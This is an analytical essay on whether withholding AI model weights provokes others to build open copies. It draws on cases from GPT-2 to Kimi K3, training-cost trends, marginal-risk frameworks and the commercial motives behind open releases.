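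Scientists have also rebuilt biology models that they could not use freely, and releasing the weights has not always stopped them. In May 2024 Google DeepMind described AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins and how other molecules attach to them, but did not release its code. Several groups rebuilt it, including Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) links the episode to the development of Boltz-1, a fully open version that a group at MIT described on 20 November 2024, just over six months after DeepMind's announcement and about the same wait as for GPT-2. DeepMind had by then released AlphaFold 3 for non-commercial use, and it still predicts protein structures better than Boltz, although the later Boltz-2 has useful features that it lacks. Two years on, researchers can still get the weights only from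 DeepMind, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026). Academics had also retrained the earlier AlphaFold 2 after DeepMind published its weights, because DeepMind had not published the training code.

### Whether copies came sooner than falling costs predict

If the cost of a training run falls by a constant factor *f* every year, a group with budget *B* can afford a run that originally cost *C* after ln(*C*/*B*) ÷ ln(*f*) years.

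Cottier estimates that OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 cost $12 million and that Meta's equivalent 23 months later cost $1.7 million, which implies that the cost fell by a factor *f* of about 2.8 a year. At that rate, BigScience's grant, worth roughly $3 million, would have covered such a run 16 months after GPT-3. Cottier's totals, which include experiments and failed runs, give 31 months instead. BigScience started training BLOOM after 21 months, between these two estimates, so there is no clear sign that anger at OpenAI hurried it.

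GPT-2 is different because Google let the students use its chips, so their copies came much sooner than their own budgets would have allowed. Leahy spent less than $1,000 of his own money on a job that originally cost about $43,000. At the 2.5-fold annual fall in cost that Karpathy calculated, he would have had to wait about four years for the job to become that cheap.

Cost did not limit how quickly GPT-4 or o1 was replicated. Meta used about 1.8 times as much compute for Llama 3.1 as Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so it did not wait for a cheaper training run. DeepSeek could already afford the training that turned its base model into R1.

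Kimi K3 came out no earlier than the existing trend for Chinese models would suggest. Mowshowitz reports that its preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the trend line. If Mythos had provoked Moonshot into moving faster, we would expect K3 to be above the line. One model is weak evidence, but this result fits the other signs that Moonshot had started work before Anthropic's announcement.

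Models are also getting cheaper to run, whether or not anyone copies them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They attribute a roughly 3-fold yearly fall to better methods. A model that only large companies can run at release may therefore be affordable for a small group to run within a couple of years.

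### Who would have built a model anyway

Leahy, the Brown students, the OpenLLaMA team and the Shanghai group that tried to copy o1 would probably not have built their models if they could have downloaded the originals on suitable terms. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta were already training large models for their own purposes. EleutherAI and BigScience fall in between, because access was only one of their motives.

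The people most motivated by withholding could match a closed model only when it was small or when somebody lent them hardware. The open models closest to GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview came from companies that would have been building large models anyway. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and z.ai combined. Volunteers have far less compute than either of those Chinese companies.

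Epoch AI's newsletter also describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which laboratories put effort into a technique because another laboratory has shown that it works. Its examples are o1 and AlphaFold 2, the latter of which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Like the publicity around GPT-3, this effect does not depend on withholding the weights.

### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

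How much a copy matters depends on whom it helps. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe set out how to judge this for research that people could misuse. For attackers, the two questions are whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or getting it from one another, and whether they could use it. Publication most helps attackers in what Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves.

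Shevlane and Dafoe also ask how many people will look for a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to spread. Computer security does well on all three, since programmers can often fix a flaw in weeks and software updates itself over the internet. Many uses of AI exploit human habits, which are harder to change. In one of their examples, criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is useful, and no update can stop people doing it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster science, so this is not an argument for secrecy in general.

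When a model is expensive to train but cheap to run, many people can afford to run it but not to train it. An open copy helps all of them at once. Kimi K3's size limits how many people it helps immediately.

Defenders' ability to repair software is a weaker argument for releasing hacking models openly than it first appears, because repairs take time to reach users and show attackers where the flaws were. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox worked between a repair's release and its installation. A small organisation that installs updates late gains little from having the same model as its attackers.

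### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk is the danger that releasing a model adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to assess it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists in six steps:

1. Specify the threat.
2. Analyse the risk that exists without open models.
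3. Analyse the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of the added risk.
5. Analyse how hard it would be to defend against it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

By January 2025, Bengio and colleagues reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of releasing a model openly by comparing it with what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues had found in 2024 that the evidence was insufficient to do this for most kinds of misuse, and according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

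Once somebody publishes a copy, releasing the original adds almost no risk, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss. This argument is weak because every developer can use it in turn. Suppose ten developers each publish a model that lets attackers succeed 5% more often than the last one. Each can accurately report a small added risk, but after the tenth release attackers succeed 63% more often than at the start.

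Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tell researchers to ignore the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask instead "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This avoids the problem if the field acts together. But Anthropic cannot decide for Moonshot, and a developer that holds back alone may lose customers without stopping the spread. I think the marginal test is better for predicting what one release will do, and Shevlane and Dafoe's question is better for setting a rule that many developers must follow.

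### Why companies that are behind publish

Habibi compared major language models by their scores on a widely used test. When a model scored 10 points out of 100 higher than the best open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. This is a correlation, but it suggests that companies publish when they have little to lose. Large technology companies were also about 20% more likely to publish than other businesses.

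In Habibi's explanation, a company can either sell access to a model now or publish it and let outsiders improve it. Improvements are worth more to a company with many products that could use the model, unless the company is so dominant that outside help hardly matters. Meta, with its social networks, fits this well. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) similarly describes the leading model as OpenAI's business goal but a tool for Meta's other goals.

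The model fits Moonshot and DeepSeek less well, because it predicts that small companies with few products will stay closed and charge for access. Shortages of chips for serving customers and American trade limits may explain why these two companies publish instead.

When a leading developer withholds its best model, it leaves the market for open models to weaker companies. If it published that model, a weaker company would gain little attention by publishing a second-best one. Withholding can therefore provoke open releases even if nobody is angry about it, and I find this explanation more convincing than the one about resentful programmers. But the resulting open model is usually a few months behind the one the leader could have published.

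Users' choices also suggest commercial competition more than protest against closed models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that scientists at Chinese institutions were substantially more likely to choose Chinese open-weight models, but not other open ones. If they simply wanted openness, we would expect them to choose more of both.

Companies also respond to open releases. Baidu abandoned its closed approach after DeepSeek-R1 and cited DeepSeek as a reason. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that American laboratories published open-weight models after R1, and that other Chinese laboratories had the largest share price falls after Kimi K3's release. For a company that is already behind, competing with a free model may be a stronger reason to publish its own than competing with a closed leader.

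### How each kind of limit affects copying

Developers and governments can restrict a model in several ways, which differ in how much they make outsiders want a copy and how much they help outsiders build one.

| Limit | Effect on the motive to copy | What copiers still have | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Almost none, because outsiders don't know what they are missing | Rumours and departing staff | Gopher, for a year |
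| Staged release | Weak for those willing to wait, stronger for researchers who need the full model now | Smaller versions and a paper | GPT-2 |
| API | Strong, because customers learn what the model can do and dislike the terms | Answers to train on | GPT-3, o1 |
| Researcher access | Strong for businesses and rejected applicants | Leaked weights | LLaMA |
| Partner list | Strong for excluded rivals and defenders | Very little | Mythos Preview |
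| National ban | Strong and lasting, because a whole market needs a substitute | Answers obtained through false accounts | OpenAI's 2024 block on China |
| Limit on compute | Little effect on any one model, but a strong motive to save compute | Published methods and older chips | American chip controls |

An API gives others a reason to copy a model and a way to do it. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1 into another model, and that MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion from Claude. Limiting access to a list of partners cuts off most of that supply, and filters on an API may cut off some of it. Mowshowitz relays an unconfirmed suggestion that K3 was weak at hacking because Moonshot had trained it on answers from Claude Fable 5, which refused hacking requests.

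Silence provokes least, but it also prevents outsiders from preparing defences or checking the developer's claims.

Limits on compute make models harder to copy. Epoch AI doubts that distillation and borrowed ideas can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, though they probably shrink the gap severalfold. But a shortage also pushes laboratories to find methods that need less compute, and once they publish those methods, anyone can use them.

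Governments can shorten a developer's lead by restricting only closed models. The White House's voluntary review covers certain closed models but reportedly not open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Mowshowitz says Moonshot did not submit K3. If American developers wait 30 days for a review and Moonshot does not, the time they gain by withholding shrinks by up to a month.

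### The best case for and against the provocation claim

Those who think withholding backfires can point to LLaMA's restrictive licence, and to Leahy, who went from copying GPT-2 to helping found EleutherAI. Meta later trained OPT-175B partly on text from EleutherAI. Their claim also requires only one developer willing to publish a model, and *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites evidence that the number of developers releasing open-weight models has grown faster since 2023 than the number releasing closed ones.

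The best evidence against the idea that withholding speeds a model's spread is that the public had to wait in every case, though only a week for LLaMA. To outweigh that wait, the people and tools left by copying projects would have to bring later models forward by more than publication would have, and publication also trains new builders. The help from copying projects looks small for large companies, since Cottier estimates that missing code delayed Meta's copy of GPT-3 by only about two weeks.

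I think the claim that withholding a model provokes copies is strongest for models like GPT-2, which a student or small company can afford to copy with some help. It is weakest for the most expensive models, because the people who most resent the restriction cannot build them, and the companies that can build them have other reasons to publish.
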